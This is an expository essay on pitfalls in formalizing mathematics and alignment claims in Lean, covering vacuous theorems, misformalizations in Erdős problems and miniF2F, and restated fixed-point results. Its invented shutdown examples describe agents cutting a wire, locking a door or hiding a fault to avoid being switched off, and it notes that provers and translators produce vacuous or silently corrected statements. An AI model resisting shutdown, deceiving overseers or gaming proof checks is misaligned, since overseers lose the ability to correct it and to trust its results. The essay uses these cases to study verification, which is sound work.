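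An alignment theorist could easily prove a trivially true statement without noticing. Suppose someone uses the ordinary integral in Lean's library to prove that a policy's expected harm is at most 0.01. If rare disasters are so severe that the average harm is infinite, the integral returns 0 and the bound holds, so the guarantee would be easiest to prove for the worst policies. Or suppose a theorist counts violations before and after adding a safety filter, and proves that before − after ≥ 0. If the counts are natural numbers, this holds in Lean for every filter, including one that doubles the violations, because subtraction returns 0 when the result would be negative.

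### Contradictions that judges do not notice

A careful reader can see most of these flaws, but not all. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a hard case while formalizing an online handbook of mathematical functions. The entry gives approximate formulas for zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. These are the complex numbers z = x + iy, with x and y both positive, at which C(z) = 0. The handbook numbers them by increasing absolute value, or distance from the origin. The machine-written Lean version instead required a list of every zero in that quadrant, in strictly increasing order of x.

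The hypotheses require a list of the zeros in order of increasing real part, and no such list exists. The function has a mirror symmetry, so if x + iy is a zero then y + ix is one too. Far from the origin there are zeros ever closer to the real axis, and the real parts of their mirror images approach 0. No zero has the smallest real part, so the list cannot have a first entry. The hypotheses therefore contradict each other, and the formulas follow from them whether or not the formulas are correct.

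Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" would not have been enough to repair the statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list cannot include both.

The Lean version passed two checks by language models. In one, a model compared it directly with the handbook. In the other, a model translated it back into English, and a second model compared the translation with the handbook. Every other method in the study also accepted it, and its proof compiled. The conflict between the hypotheses is easy to miss because each one looks reasonable, and a reader has to work out where the zeros are to see it. Mei and Douglas found the conflict by reviewing the proof. They then built an automatic check for proofs of this kind, and it flags the statement. That is only weak evidence that the check works on other statements, because this case prompted them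 to build it.

### Errors inherited from a wrong definition

A wrong definition can affect every theorem that uses it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its translation of a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the Lean, and human experts corrected it.

One of the textbook's proof rules allows a step from a claim about y to the same claim about everything, but only if y is arbitrary, meaning that y does not appear in any premise. Without this condition, one could go from "if y is even, then y is even" to "if y is even, then everything is even". The condition comes at the end of a long definition, and the agent left out both it and a second condition. Lean reported no error, because a definition is neither true nor false.

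The mistake was found only when an agent tried to prove a later theorem and kept failing on the cases that involved this rule. The agent could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to trace the problem to its source. The error could have survived if the agent had instead been trying to prove that the system can derive every valid statement. Leaving out a condition allows more derivations, so the error would not have made that proof harder.

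According to Feng and colleagues, agents that inherit a false statement tend to work around it instead of correcting it, because a proper rewrite takes more effort. More unfaithful statements then build on it, until someone has to revert the whole chain. The experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

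The project did not judge quality by the number of missing proofs. The team counted a faithful statement as progress even if its proof was missing, and reverted a proved statement that was unfaithful. A theorem count would include only the unfaithful one. It would also have included every theorem that depended on a false definition. In alignment theory, a group that defined "honest answer" too loosely might prove forty lemmas about honesty before anyone noticed the mistake.

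### Checks for triviality, and what each one misses

A reviewer can begin by running Lean's simplest automatic proof methods on the statement. These will quickly prove it if its conclusion is literally `True`, uses a concept defined as `True`, or relies on a subtraction that cannot go below zero. They probably won't find a contradiction that depends on real mathematics, as in the Fresnel case. They may also fail on version C of the extreme value theorem, whose proof is only one line but requires choosing x = y.

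Finding a trivial proof is a reason to look closer at a statement, not to reject it, because some useful statements are easy to prove. The off-switch inequality, for example, has a one-line proof. Mei and Douglas searched three existing collections of formal statements for trivial proofs and, where complete proofs were available, for proofs that did not depend on their goals. They flagged 39 statements, of which 21 were false alarms.

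The search for proofs that ignore their goals replaces the goal with an arbitrary proposition unrelated to the hypotheses. If the old proof still compiles, it never used the goal, probably because it derived a contradiction. This would catch both the CombiBench problem and the Fresnel statement, but not version C, whose proof depends on the goal. It can also miss contradictory hypotheses if the proof starts by splitting the goal into parts, since an arbitrary proposition can't be split and the proof no longer compiles. A reviewer can address this by using a strong prover to look for a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If the prover fails, the hypotheses may still contain a contradiction that is hard to find.

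To rule out a contradiction among the hypotheses, someone has to give an example and prove in Lean that it satisfies all of them, which can take a lot of work. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper whose theorems AI agents formalized in Lean, acknowledges that its definitions might be impossible to satisfy, in which case the main theorems apply to no space. Constructing one of the known examples, called Wolf spaces, in Lean would exclude this, but nobody has done so yet. The theorems also take published results as hypotheses, and one of those could be false in its formal version. The team reduced that risk by proving the published results in Lean one at a time.

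The example also has to be interesting. A set with a single point satisfies the hypotheses of the extreme value theorem, but a theorem that covered only such sets would be useless. The equivalent in alignment would be an agent with only one available action. Giving an example also tests only the hypotheses, so version C passes this check.

A reviewer can test a theorem's conclusion on a case where it is known to fail. The function f(x) = x has no maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because for any such number there is a larger one still below 1. A reviewer should therefore be able to prove that the conclusion of the extreme value theorem fails for this function and this set. The proof is easy with version A but impossible with version C, whose conclusion holds even here and so does not express having a maximum. A reviewer can use the same method to find definitions that are too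 loose. For example, before reading any theorem about honest answers, they can try to prove that a blatant lie does not meet the definition of an honest answer.

Mohammad and Sheikh have partly automated this kind of test. A language model writes further statements that the intended theorem should or should not imply, and Lean tries to derive them from the formal version. The method caught 89.6% of the errors they had planted in Lean statements, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model asked to judge the statements directly caught 63.3%, and rejecting every statement that a prover could not prove caught 41.2%, because many of the altered statements were still provable. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and any such test catches only errors that affect the chosen examples.

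Finally, Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a model's proof of a competition problem that compiled, looked like a normal induction and passed a text search for `sorry`, even though Lean's list included the placeholder axiom for missing proofs. The list does not include assumptions that the author wrote as hypotheses or hid in definitions, so Claude's structure with the built-in error formula would have passed this check, as would every other trivial statement described above.

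### A constructed example: the shutdown button

Here is an invented alignment theorem on which to try the checks. An agent works in steps. At each step it observes either a task or *press*, which means that someone has pressed the shutdown button, and it chooses between the actions *work* and *off*. A history is the list of observations and actions so far, and a policy π assigns an action π(h) to every history h. The theorist specifies which histories can occur under π with two rules:

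1. A history that consists of one task can occur.
2. If h can occur, then h followed by the action π(h) and a new task can occur.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every history h that can occur under π, if h ends in *press*, then π(h) = *off*. In other words, the agent always turns off when the button is pressed.

The theorem is true of every policy, including one that always chooses *work*, because the button is never pressed in any history that can occur. Both rules end a history with a task, and the theorist forgot to write a rule that ends one with *press*. Because of this omission, the theorem needs no assumption about how anyone trained the agent, which makes it seem remarkably strong.

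Lean's simplest tactics may not reveal that the statement is trivially true, because the proof has to handle the two rules separately. But the proof is still only a few lines long, which should make a reviewer suspicious of a theorem about all possible agents.

Replacing the goal works only if the reviewer first separates the theorem's hypotheses from its conclusion. The natural way to write the theorem in Lean puts everything after "for every policy π" into the goal. If the reviewer replaces all of that with an arbitrary proposition, the proof stops compiling and the theorem appears to pass. The reviewer has to move the history h, the condition that it can occur and the condition that it ends in *press* into the hypotheses, leaving only π(h) = *off* as the goal. The proof then still compiles with an arbitrary goal, because it uses nothing about what π does.

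Exhibiting an object requires the same care. A policy alone is easy to exhibit and proves nothing. The reviewer needs a policy together with a history that can occur under it and ends in *press*, but no such history exists.

The best non-example is the policy that always keeps working, even when the shutdown button is pressed. It should violate the theorem's conclusion, but one can prove that it satisfies the conclusion. This is probably the most useful result to show the theorist, who can see the problem without an explanation of vacuous truth. The list of axioms would contain nothing unusual.

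To repair the model, the theorist can add a third rule: if h can occur, then h followed by π(h) and *press* can occur. The theorem is then false for the policy that always works, so the theorist has to say which policies it covers. If an "obedient" policy is defined as one that chooses *off* whenever the history ends in *press*, then the theorem that obedient policies obey the button only restates the definition, as its one-line proof would show. A more substantial theorem would derive obedience from something else, such as the agent's uncertainty about what people want, as in the off-switch game.

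Even in the repaired model, a policy can satisfy the conclusion vacuously. Suppose the agent has another action, *lock*, which locks the door to the room with the button, and the third rule applies only while the door is unlocked. A policy that locks the door at the first step never observes *press*, so it satisfies the conclusion without having to obey. Finding a history with *press* under some other policy would not reveal this, so the reviewer has to think of the door-locking policy and test it as a non-example.

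The theorist might then add the hypothesis that the agent never locks the door. Feng and colleagues list this kind of move in their catalogue of 13 failures as "silent strengthening", because a hypothesis added to rule out a counterexample also narrows the claim. The new theorem would be sound and need not be trivial, but it would no longer show whether the agent accepts being shut down.

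## Checking that the theorem answers the question that was asked

The theorem about agents that never lock the door is consistent and not trivial, but it answers a narrower question than the theorist began with. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the informal claim behind it, and a *misformalization* if it does not. Triviality checks can't find a misformalization like this one because nothing is wrong with the statement by itself, so somebody has to compare it with what the theorist meant to ask.

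### DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

The best figures on how often this goes wrong come from the problems of Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems still listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what became of the answers. (This is a different team from the one that translated a logic textbook into Lean.)

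Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean, and its built-in verifier passed 212 of them as possibly correct. Human mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, quickly cut these to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined the 27 closely and asked outside experts for help when they could not tell whether a solution was new. The graders marked 12 of the 212 answers as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows:

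| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) answered the wrong question. The team calls these "mathematically meaningless". Misreading a problem often, but not always, made it trivial to solve.

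These totals are consistent, though the split between 50 and 13 is less exact than it looks. Only 27 answers reached the specialists, so the first round must have set aside at least 36 of the 63 correct ones, presumably as misreadings. The team admits that this round may have been noisy, and it could have lost a few good answers. But the count was substantially higher before the team searched the literature and consulted outsiders, and the final 13 include three problems that Aletheia solved only in part.

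Most of the misreadings happened because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often chose another legitimate meaning of a technical term. For example, a set of positive integers is "complete" in the strong sense if sums of distinct members give every positive integer, and in the weak sense if they give all but finitely many. The set {2, 3, 4, …} is complete only in the weak sense, because no sum of its members equals 1. Problem 348 is about how many members a complete set can lose before it stops being complete. According to the website primereboot, a mathematician named van Doorn has settled the open cases for the strong sense, but Erdős and his co-author Ronald Graham most likely meant the weak one.

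Other errors were in the listed question itself. Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. It asks whether there must be a point whose distances to the others are nearly all different. Aletheia answered no, with a simple counterexample. It put half the points on the vertical axis and half on the horizontal axis, each half symmetric about the center. From a point on the vertical axis, (x, 0) and (−x, 0) are equally far away, so the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 different distances. The points on its own axis give fewer than n/2 more, which makes fewer than 3n/4 in all. (Using powers of 3 on one axis and powers of 2 on the other ensures that no four points share a circle.)

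Aletheia's answer to problem 654 is correct for the question on the website. But elsewhere Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's points all lie on two lines. Aletheia identified the extra condition and attempted that case too, but its attempt was wrong. The team counted the problem among the 13, as partly solved, though a stricter grader could have put it with the 50.

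The appendix to the paper covers problem 75, which Erdős himself misstated. The problem is about coloring the points of an infinite graph so that connected points have different colors. Erdős asked for a graph that needs ℵ₁ colors (the smallest uncountable number), although every finite piece of it contains a large set of points with no connections among them. Aletheia gave a correct proof based on a published theorem. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that the graph was also supposed to have exactly ℵ₁ points. The website had accurately copied the question from a paper where Erdős left out this condition, though he had included it in two others. The omission matters because another DeepMind model solved a stronger version of the listed problem with a graph that has more than ℵ₁ points.

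Lean would not have helped with the 50. In a Lean community thread, *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers points out that formalization can help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but does much less to show whether the correct ones proved anything interesting. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the paper, writes there that he had pushed for autoformalization, but his colleagues turned it down because of the effort of checking that the statements were right.

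### Erdős problem 124

Two months before that paper appeared, mathematicians argued over a single case. In late November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The mathematician Boris Alexeev ran the system.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of given bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The bases must each be at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1), added up over all the bases d, must come to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

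Erdős asked this question in two versions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in the company's collection of formally stated conjectures, gives both in Lean. The original, from the 1996 paper *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues), allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, for some k of at least 1, which excludes the number 1. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if all of them were even, every sum would be even. Two 1997 collections of Erdős's problems repeated the question without either condition, so 1 = d⁰ counts as a power of every base. Aristotle proved the 1997 version.

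The problem is easy when the ones are included. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Suppose that the powers used so far have sum S and that every number up to S is a sum of some of them. By Brown's criterion, if the next power M is at most S + 1, including it extends the range to S + M without a gap. This condition always holds. For each base d, the powers used so far add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next power of d. Since D is at least M, this is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). Adding over all the bases gives S ≥ M − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The sums therefore include every positive whole number, not only the large numbers. In the 1996 version with bases 3, 4 and 7, the smallest power is at least 3, so 1 and 2 can't be made and the argument fails at the first step.

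The Lean community discussed the news in a thread called *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, wanted someone who cares about Erdős problems to confirm the statement before everyone got excited, and he suspected an issue with DeepMind's formal version. Bloom then confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved something Erdős did ask, but said it was at the level of a mathematics competition. He doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it in nearly thirty years, and he had only copied it onto his site. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors overlooked it.

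Some people in the thread were more positive. Buzzard thought that if the statement was faithful and nobody had solved the problem before, the proof was a very rare event and a reason for Mathlib to add the definitions needed to state harder problems. Another participant said that Aristotle had undeniably made the remaining list more interesting by removing an easy item. There is also a good case for calling the episode a success for formalization. Nobody had noticed that the 1997 wording made the problem easy until a machine tried to solve it, and DeepMind's collection now has two separate, precise statements, one solved and one open.

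I would not read much more into it as mathematics, and neither did Bloom.

However, a count of solved problems gives Problem 124 the same weight as any other. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) lists 318 Erdős problems with a solution in Lean by 17 October 2026, a total that does not distinguish easy readings from hard ones. Bloom has since helped to build a test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), for which he selected 68 of 652 open problems based on their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

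### How reliably people and models judge a translation

Reading every formal statement takes time, so developers often ask a language model to do it. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared such a judge with human experts. They used miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from competitions and textbooks, and had two specialized models, Herald and Kimina, translate the English problems into Lean. The automated judge checked each translation by turning it back into English, as in Mei and Douglas's study. For the test half of the benchmark, the two kinds of judge accepted these shares of the translations:

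| Translator | Attempts per problem | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The automated judge was too lenient when the translator had 128 attempts and too strict when the translator had one. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that more attempts give the judge more chances to hallucinate a match. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations (an invented figure) and its errors are independent, it has about a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 bad translations (1 − 0.97¹²⁸). Some of the disagreement between the judge and the human experts may instead arise because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled. Still, anyone who generates many formal statements and keeps one that a model approves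 should expect the same problem.

Unfaithful translations also inflate the success rate of provers. Goedel-V2 found accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems in Kimina's translation, but its score fell to 49.2% when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for grossly simplified versions. Much of this gap came from errors in the benchmark, miniF2F. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of its Lean statements, along with errors in the English, and on one corrected version the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. Researchers had been using miniF2F for about four years by then, so human reading doesn't guarantee faithful translations either.

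Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested in *FaithformBench* whether translators preserve mistakes. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. A faithful translation of a false step is a false Lean statement, which a prover should be able to refute. If the prover proves it instead, the translator has made a *silent correction*. In one case, the original step assumed 3ˣ = 5, and the altered version replaced 45 with 51. The translator Kimina made x a real number in the correct step but a natural number in the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a vacuously true theorem.

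All four specialized translators often silently corrected false steps, and those that were better at translating correct steps did so more. Cornish and colleagues think the corrections are probably a side effect of training the translators to produce provable Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made them much less often. The test can't find every kind of unfaithfulness, since a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

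A theorist testing a conjecture needs a translator that preserves any mistakes in it. Suppose the conjecture is that in the off-switch game it is always best to wait for the person's decision, even if the person sometimes errs. In the example given earlier, this is false once the error rate passes 40%. If the translator silently assumed that the person never errs, the translated statement could be proved, and the theorist would miss the 40% limit.

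### Five checks and their costs

The first precaution is for a person to write the final statement and let the machine write only the proof. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Alexeev did this for Erdős problem 367, formalizing the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". The whole formalization took two to three hours. This precaution requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject, and who reads any definitions that a machine supplied. That person can still misunderstand the problem, or faithfully copy a flawed source, as Bloom's site did with problem 75.

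Next, someone who has not seen the original claim can translate the formal statement back into English, and a third person can compare the two versions. The translator should not know what the statement is for, since people tend to read what they expect to find. This requires a second Lean reader, who may need an hour or two for a statement with many new definitions. Language models can do the translation with almost no human time, but the miniF2F results are a reason not to rely on them for the comparison. Back-translation is also poor at catching errors that sound natural in English. For instance, the contradictory statement about zeros of the Fresnel integral passed such a check.

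Two people can also formalize the claim separately and then ask a prover to show that their versions are equivalent. This doubles the work of writing statements, but a disagreement usually means that the English was ambiguous. The comparison should be between the definitions, because any two proved theorems are equivalent, since both are true. If both theorems say that certain agents are safe, the reviewer should ask for a proof that any given agent meets the first definition of "safe" exactly when it meets the second, and likewise for "certain agents". Two people who start from the same flawed text can still make the same mistake, as can two models with similar training data.

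Checking test cases takes less work. The best cases are ones where the intended claim and its nearest rival disagree. For problem 124, a reviewer could check whether the formal statement lets one write the number 1 as a sum of powers, which the 1997 version allows and the 1996 version does not. Each case may take only minutes to check, but someone has to think of the rival reading first.

Finally, whoever posed the problem can sign off on the statement. That person is often busy and may not read Lean, so they may be approving an English paraphrase. They can also be wrong about their own problem, or may no longer be alive. Erdős died in 1996, and the original wording of his problem 728 allowed unwanted trivial solutions, so the community around Bloom's site had to reconstruct what he meant. Tao described the later AI solution as in the spirit of the problem as they had reconstructed it. It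 is best to get the sign-off before anyone starts a prover, because a poser who has seen the proof may be tempted to decide they meant something harder if it disappoints them, or to accept something easier if they want the credit.

The first three checks compare the formal statement with a text, so they cannot find an error in the text itself. Only test cases and the judgement of the person who posed the question can do that. Alignment theorists usually have no agreed text to start from, so they should probably use those two checks first.

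### A constructed example: three readings of "does not resist shutdown"

Here is an invented case in which the choice of reading decides whether a theorem is true. An agent earns 10 points if it works to the end without receiving a shutdown signal. If the signal arrives, the agent earns s points for turning off and nothing for carrying on, where s is between 0 and 10. A person presses the shutdown button with probability 30%. Before it starts work, the agent can do one of three things:

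- leave everything alone;
- hide a fault from the person, at a cost of 0.5 points, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%;
- cut the wire, at a cost of 1 point, so that the signal never arrives even if the person presses the button.

A theorist claims that an agent that maximizes its expected score does not resist shutdown, whatever the value of s. The claim has at least three formal readings, from weakest to strongest:

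1. If the signal reaches the agent, the agent turns off.
2. If the person presses the button, the agent turns off.
3. Reading 2 holds, and the person is at least as likely to press the button as if the agent had left everything alone.

Each reading implies the one before it, since the signal arrives only if someone has pressed the button. The readings are still different claims, as the expected scores show. Leaving everything alone has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3s = 7 + 0.3s. Hiding the fault has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1s − 0.5 = 8.5 + 0.1s. Cutting the wire has an expected score of 9.

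| Reward for turning off | Best first move | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | Cut the wire (9, against 8.8 and 7.9) | holds | fails | fails |
| s = 6 | Hide the fault (9.1, against 9 and 8.8) | holds | holds | fails |
| s = 9 | Leave everything alone (9.7, against 9.4 and 9) | holds | holds | holds |

Reading 1 is true for every s, and its proof takes one line: turning off earns s, carrying on earns 0, and s is greater than 0. The theorist's claim, as stated, is false under the other two readings, because reading 2 holds only if s is above 5 and reading 3 only if s is above 7.5.

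A prover could settle all three readings in this tiny model, but one rewarded only for accepted proofs would do best with reading 1. In a more realistic model, it would probably settle reading 1 first anyway, because the proof only has to consider what the agent does once the signal arrives. Reading 2 requires checking every action that could interfere with the signal, and reading 3 requires a model of how the person decides. Results on the miniF2F benchmark are consistent with this. One older prover solved 26 of the 36 problems that the benchmark had grossly simplified, but only 7 of the 36 after Ospanov and colleagues corrected them.

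Back-translation might not catch the problem, because a hurried reviewer could accept "If the shutdown signal arrives, the agent turns off" as a fair paraphrase of "the agent does not resist shutdown". Two independent formalizations would be more likely to expose the ambiguity, and the wire-cutting agent is a test case that immediately rules out reading 1.

The theorist still has to choose between the other two readings, and the strongest may not be the right one. Suppose the agent could repair the fault instead of hiding it. An honest repair would give the person less reason to press the button, so it would violate reading 3, but most people would not call it resisting shutdown. The theorist may therefore want a fourth reading that forbids deceiving the person but allows giving them good reasons not to press. Stating that reading requires a definition of deception.

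## Telling a new result from a restatement of a known one

A theorem can be consistent, faithful to its author's question and correctly proved, and still be a *minor result*, meaning that it follows quickly from known theorems and doesn't change anyone else's work. Lean accepts a minor result like any other theorem, and a reader who doesn't know the older theorems may mistake it for a discovery.

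The best-documented case comes from fixed-point theory, a branch of analysis, where researchers have published papers showing that much of the field's new work, sometimes including their own, restated known results.

### Cone metric spaces

The older theorem is Banach's contraction principle, from 1922. A *metric* d gives every pair of points a distance, which is zero only if the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). A map T is a *contraction* if, for some fixed γ below 1, d(Tx, Ty) ≤ γ d(x, y) for all x and y. Banach proved that if the space is complete (roughly, has no missing points), a contraction has exactly one fixed point, a point x with Tx = x. Applying T repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. For example, if you lay a map of a city on the ground inside that city, exactly one point of the map lies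 directly above the place it represents.

Mathematicians use the principle to prove that equations have solutions, so a more general version would be useful. In 2007 Huang and Zhang proposed measuring distance with vectors instead of numbers. They fixed a *cone* K, a set of vectors that serve as the nonnegative numbers, and wrote u ≤ v when v − u lies in K. A *cone metric* p gives each pair of points a vector in K and obeys the three rules for a metric. The distance between two towns could then be a pair such as (3 hours, 50 euros). One pair is at most another if it is no larger in either component. Some pairs, such as (3, 50) and (2, 80), are not comparable, which makes the theory look much richer than the old one.

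Wei-Shih Du showed in a three-page paper in 2010 that, for the basic theorems, it isn't. Du and Karapınar (2013), in *A note on cone b-metric and its related results*, restate the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Choose a vector e strictly inside the cone, and let ξ(v) be the smallest number r with v ≤ re. If e = (2, 50), then ξ(hours, euros) is the larger of hours/2 and euros/50, so the trip above has length 1.5.
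2. Define d(x, y) = ξ(p(x, y)). This is an ordinary metric. The triangle inequality carries over because ξ preserves order and ξ(u + v) ≤ ξ(u) + ξ(v).
3. A sequence converges under p exactly when it converges under d, and the space is complete under p exactly when it is complete under d.
4. Suppose p(Tx, Ty) ≤ γ p(x, y). Since ξ preserves order and ξ(γv) = γ ξ(v), it follows that d(Tx, Ty) ≤ γ d(x, y), with the same γ.
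5. Banach's theorem now gives T exactly one fixed point, which is what the cone metric theorem claims.

The argument requires a cone with an interior, because e must be an interior point. It is otherwise quite general and works for many of the more complicated contraction conditions in the literature.

Others came to the same conclusion at about the same time. Khamsi (2010), in *Remarks on cone metric spaces and fixed point theorems of contractive mappings*, called most of the new results "merely copies of the classical ones". Asadi, Vaezpour and Soleimani (2011), in *Metrizability of Cone Metric spaces*, concluded that cone metric spaces do not really generalize metric spaces. *Metrizability of Cone Metric Spaces Via Renorming the Banach Spaces* (2011) reached a similar result by changing how vector length is measured, and concluded that nobody needs to prove theorems for cone metric spaces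 at all. The reductions then began to duplicate each other. *Some Notes on the paper "The Equivalence of Cone Metric Spaces and Metric Spaces"* (2011) proves that two of the ordinary metrics people had constructed from a cone metric are equivalent. A theorem count would include the restatements, the theorems showing that they were restatements, and the theorem comparing the two metrics.

Researchers kept publishing on the topic despite this. Aleksić, Kadelburg and colleagues (2018), in *A new survey*, estimated that more than 300 papers had appeared since 2007 and tried to cite most of them. They judged most of the results to be direct consequences of ordinary metric theorems, and used an argument like Du's to derive seven families of contraction conditions at once. Stojan Radenović, who co-wrote the survey, had also co-written several of the papers on the list.

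### Two more translations

Many other papers in the field generalize Banach's theorem by adding a second map. Their condition is d(fx, fy) ≤ k d(gx, gy), with k below 1, and their conclusion is that f(x) = g(x) for some x. When g is the identity map, this is Banach's theorem, so the new version appears broader.

Haghi, Rezapour and Shahzad (2011), in *Some fixed point generalizations are not real generalizations*, give a lemma that removes the second map. The space has a subset E on which g takes each of its values exactly once. If every value of f is also a value of g, we can define a single map h on the values of g by h(g(x)) = f(x), for x in E. Under the condition, h is a contraction. If the set of values of g is complete, Banach's theorem gives a point x in E with h(g(x)) = g(x), so f(x) = g(x). Haghi and colleagues reviewed some recent results and warned authors to check that a generalization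 is real, but they did not say that every such paper adds nothing new.

A third family uses *G-metrics*, which Mustafa and Sims introduced in the mid-2000s. A G-metric assigns a number G(x, y, z) to three points at a time, much like the perimeter of a triangle. Jleli and Samet (2012), in *Remarks on G-metric spaces and fixed point theorems*, take as their model a theorem of Mustafa and colleagues, who assumed that, for any three points x, y and z, G(Tx, Ty, Tz) is at most a weighted sum of four numbers. One of these is G(x, y, z), and the other three are G(p, Tp, Tp) with p equal to each of the points in turn. The weights are positive and add up to k < 1. Jleli and Samet set z = y. They define δ(x, y) as the larger of G(x, y, y) and G(y, x, x), which is an ordinary metric, and the condition becomes

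δ(Tx, Ty) ≤ k max{δ(x, Tx), δ(y, Ty), δ(x, y)}.

Ljubomir Ćirić proved in 1974 that a map of this kind on a complete space has exactly one fixed point. The assumption covers all triples of points, but the proof needs only triples in which two points coincide, and those give no more information than pairs.

This trick fails for some nonlinear conditions. For those, Jleli and Samet use a *quasi-metric*, a distance that may depend on direction, as walking time does on a hill. But they first had to prove the quasi-metric theorem they wanted to reduce the result to. Their objection is therefore weaker than finding the result in a paper from 1974, because it shows that the third point is superfluous but not that the theorem was already known.

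### What the defenders kept

One reply to Jleli and Samet, *A new approach to G-metric and related fixed point theorems* (Asadi, Karapınar and Salimi, 2013), proves further theorems within G-metric spaces. Asadi and Karapınar had also worked on showing that other generalizations reduce to known results, so the dispute was not between two separate camps. Asadi had co-written one of the reductions of cone metrics, and Karapınar's paper with Du, also from 2013, extends that reduction to results "published, unpublished/that will be published" on a related kind of space.

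*New directions in fixed point theory in G-metric spaces* (2024) still uses G-metrics, applying them to maps that contract the perimeters of triangles, and it cites Jleli and Samet's paper. There may be new results to prove about such maps. If a condition covers only triples of three different points, the short reduction doesn't work, because it requires setting z = y.

Aleksić and colleagues list theorems about cone metrics that they believe Du's method cannot prove. One replaces the constant γ with a function φ that need not be linear, so that p(Tx, Ty) is at most φ(p(x, y)). This condition may have no counterpart for ordinary distances. Another replaces γ with a linear operator A. Applying A repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, though it may lengthen some at first. They argue that passing to an ordinary metric can't help in this case.

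That is too pessimistic, because we can choose e. Suppose distances are pairs (u, v), and T changes them to u′ ≤ 0.5u + 3v and v′ ≤ 0.5v. With e = (1, 1), the ordinary distance is the larger of u and v. Two points at distance (1, 1) might end up at distance (3.5, 0.5), so T need not be a contraction. Now take e = (10, 1), which makes the ordinary distance r the larger of u/10 and v. Then u ≤ 10r and v ≤ r, so u′ ≤ 5r + 3r = 8r and v′ ≤ 0.5r. The new ordinary distance is at most 0.8r, so Banach's theorem applies.

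The same idea works in infinitely many dimensions if the space of vectors is complete. For any c strictly inside the cone, the vector e = c + Ac + A²c + … satisfies Ae = e − c. This is smaller than e by at least a fixed proportion, which gives the contraction constant. So one of the survey's two main examples of an irreducible theorem does reduce. I would not conclude that the other one does too, but this illustrates that experts' failure to find a translation is weak evidence that none exists.

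### Honest minor work and gamed numbers

This mostly isn't misconduct. The theorems are true, and someone who published on cone metrics in 2008 could hardly have cited a reduction from 2010. But the incentives that encourage small variations also encourage cheating, which mathematicians' professional bodies have recently had to deal with.

In November 2023 Clarivate dropped mathematics from its influential annual list of highly cited researchers. It explained that mathematicians publish and cite comparatively little, so small increases distort the picture, and that the field is "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status and rewards". Agricola, Heller and colleagues (2025) agree in *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, a report for the International Mathematical Union and the International Council of Industrial and Applied Mathematics. They report that the 2019 list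 named 89 mathematicians, eleven of whom gave their main affiliation as a medical university in Taiwan that has no mathematics program. None of the 89 worked in geometry or algebra, and only five had won any of 29 major prizes.

The highly cited mathematicians also got a median of 12.9% of their citations from their own papers, compared with 0.2% for prizewinners. Seven of the 89 appear in a database of retractions, mostly for suspected use of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), plagiarism or duplication.

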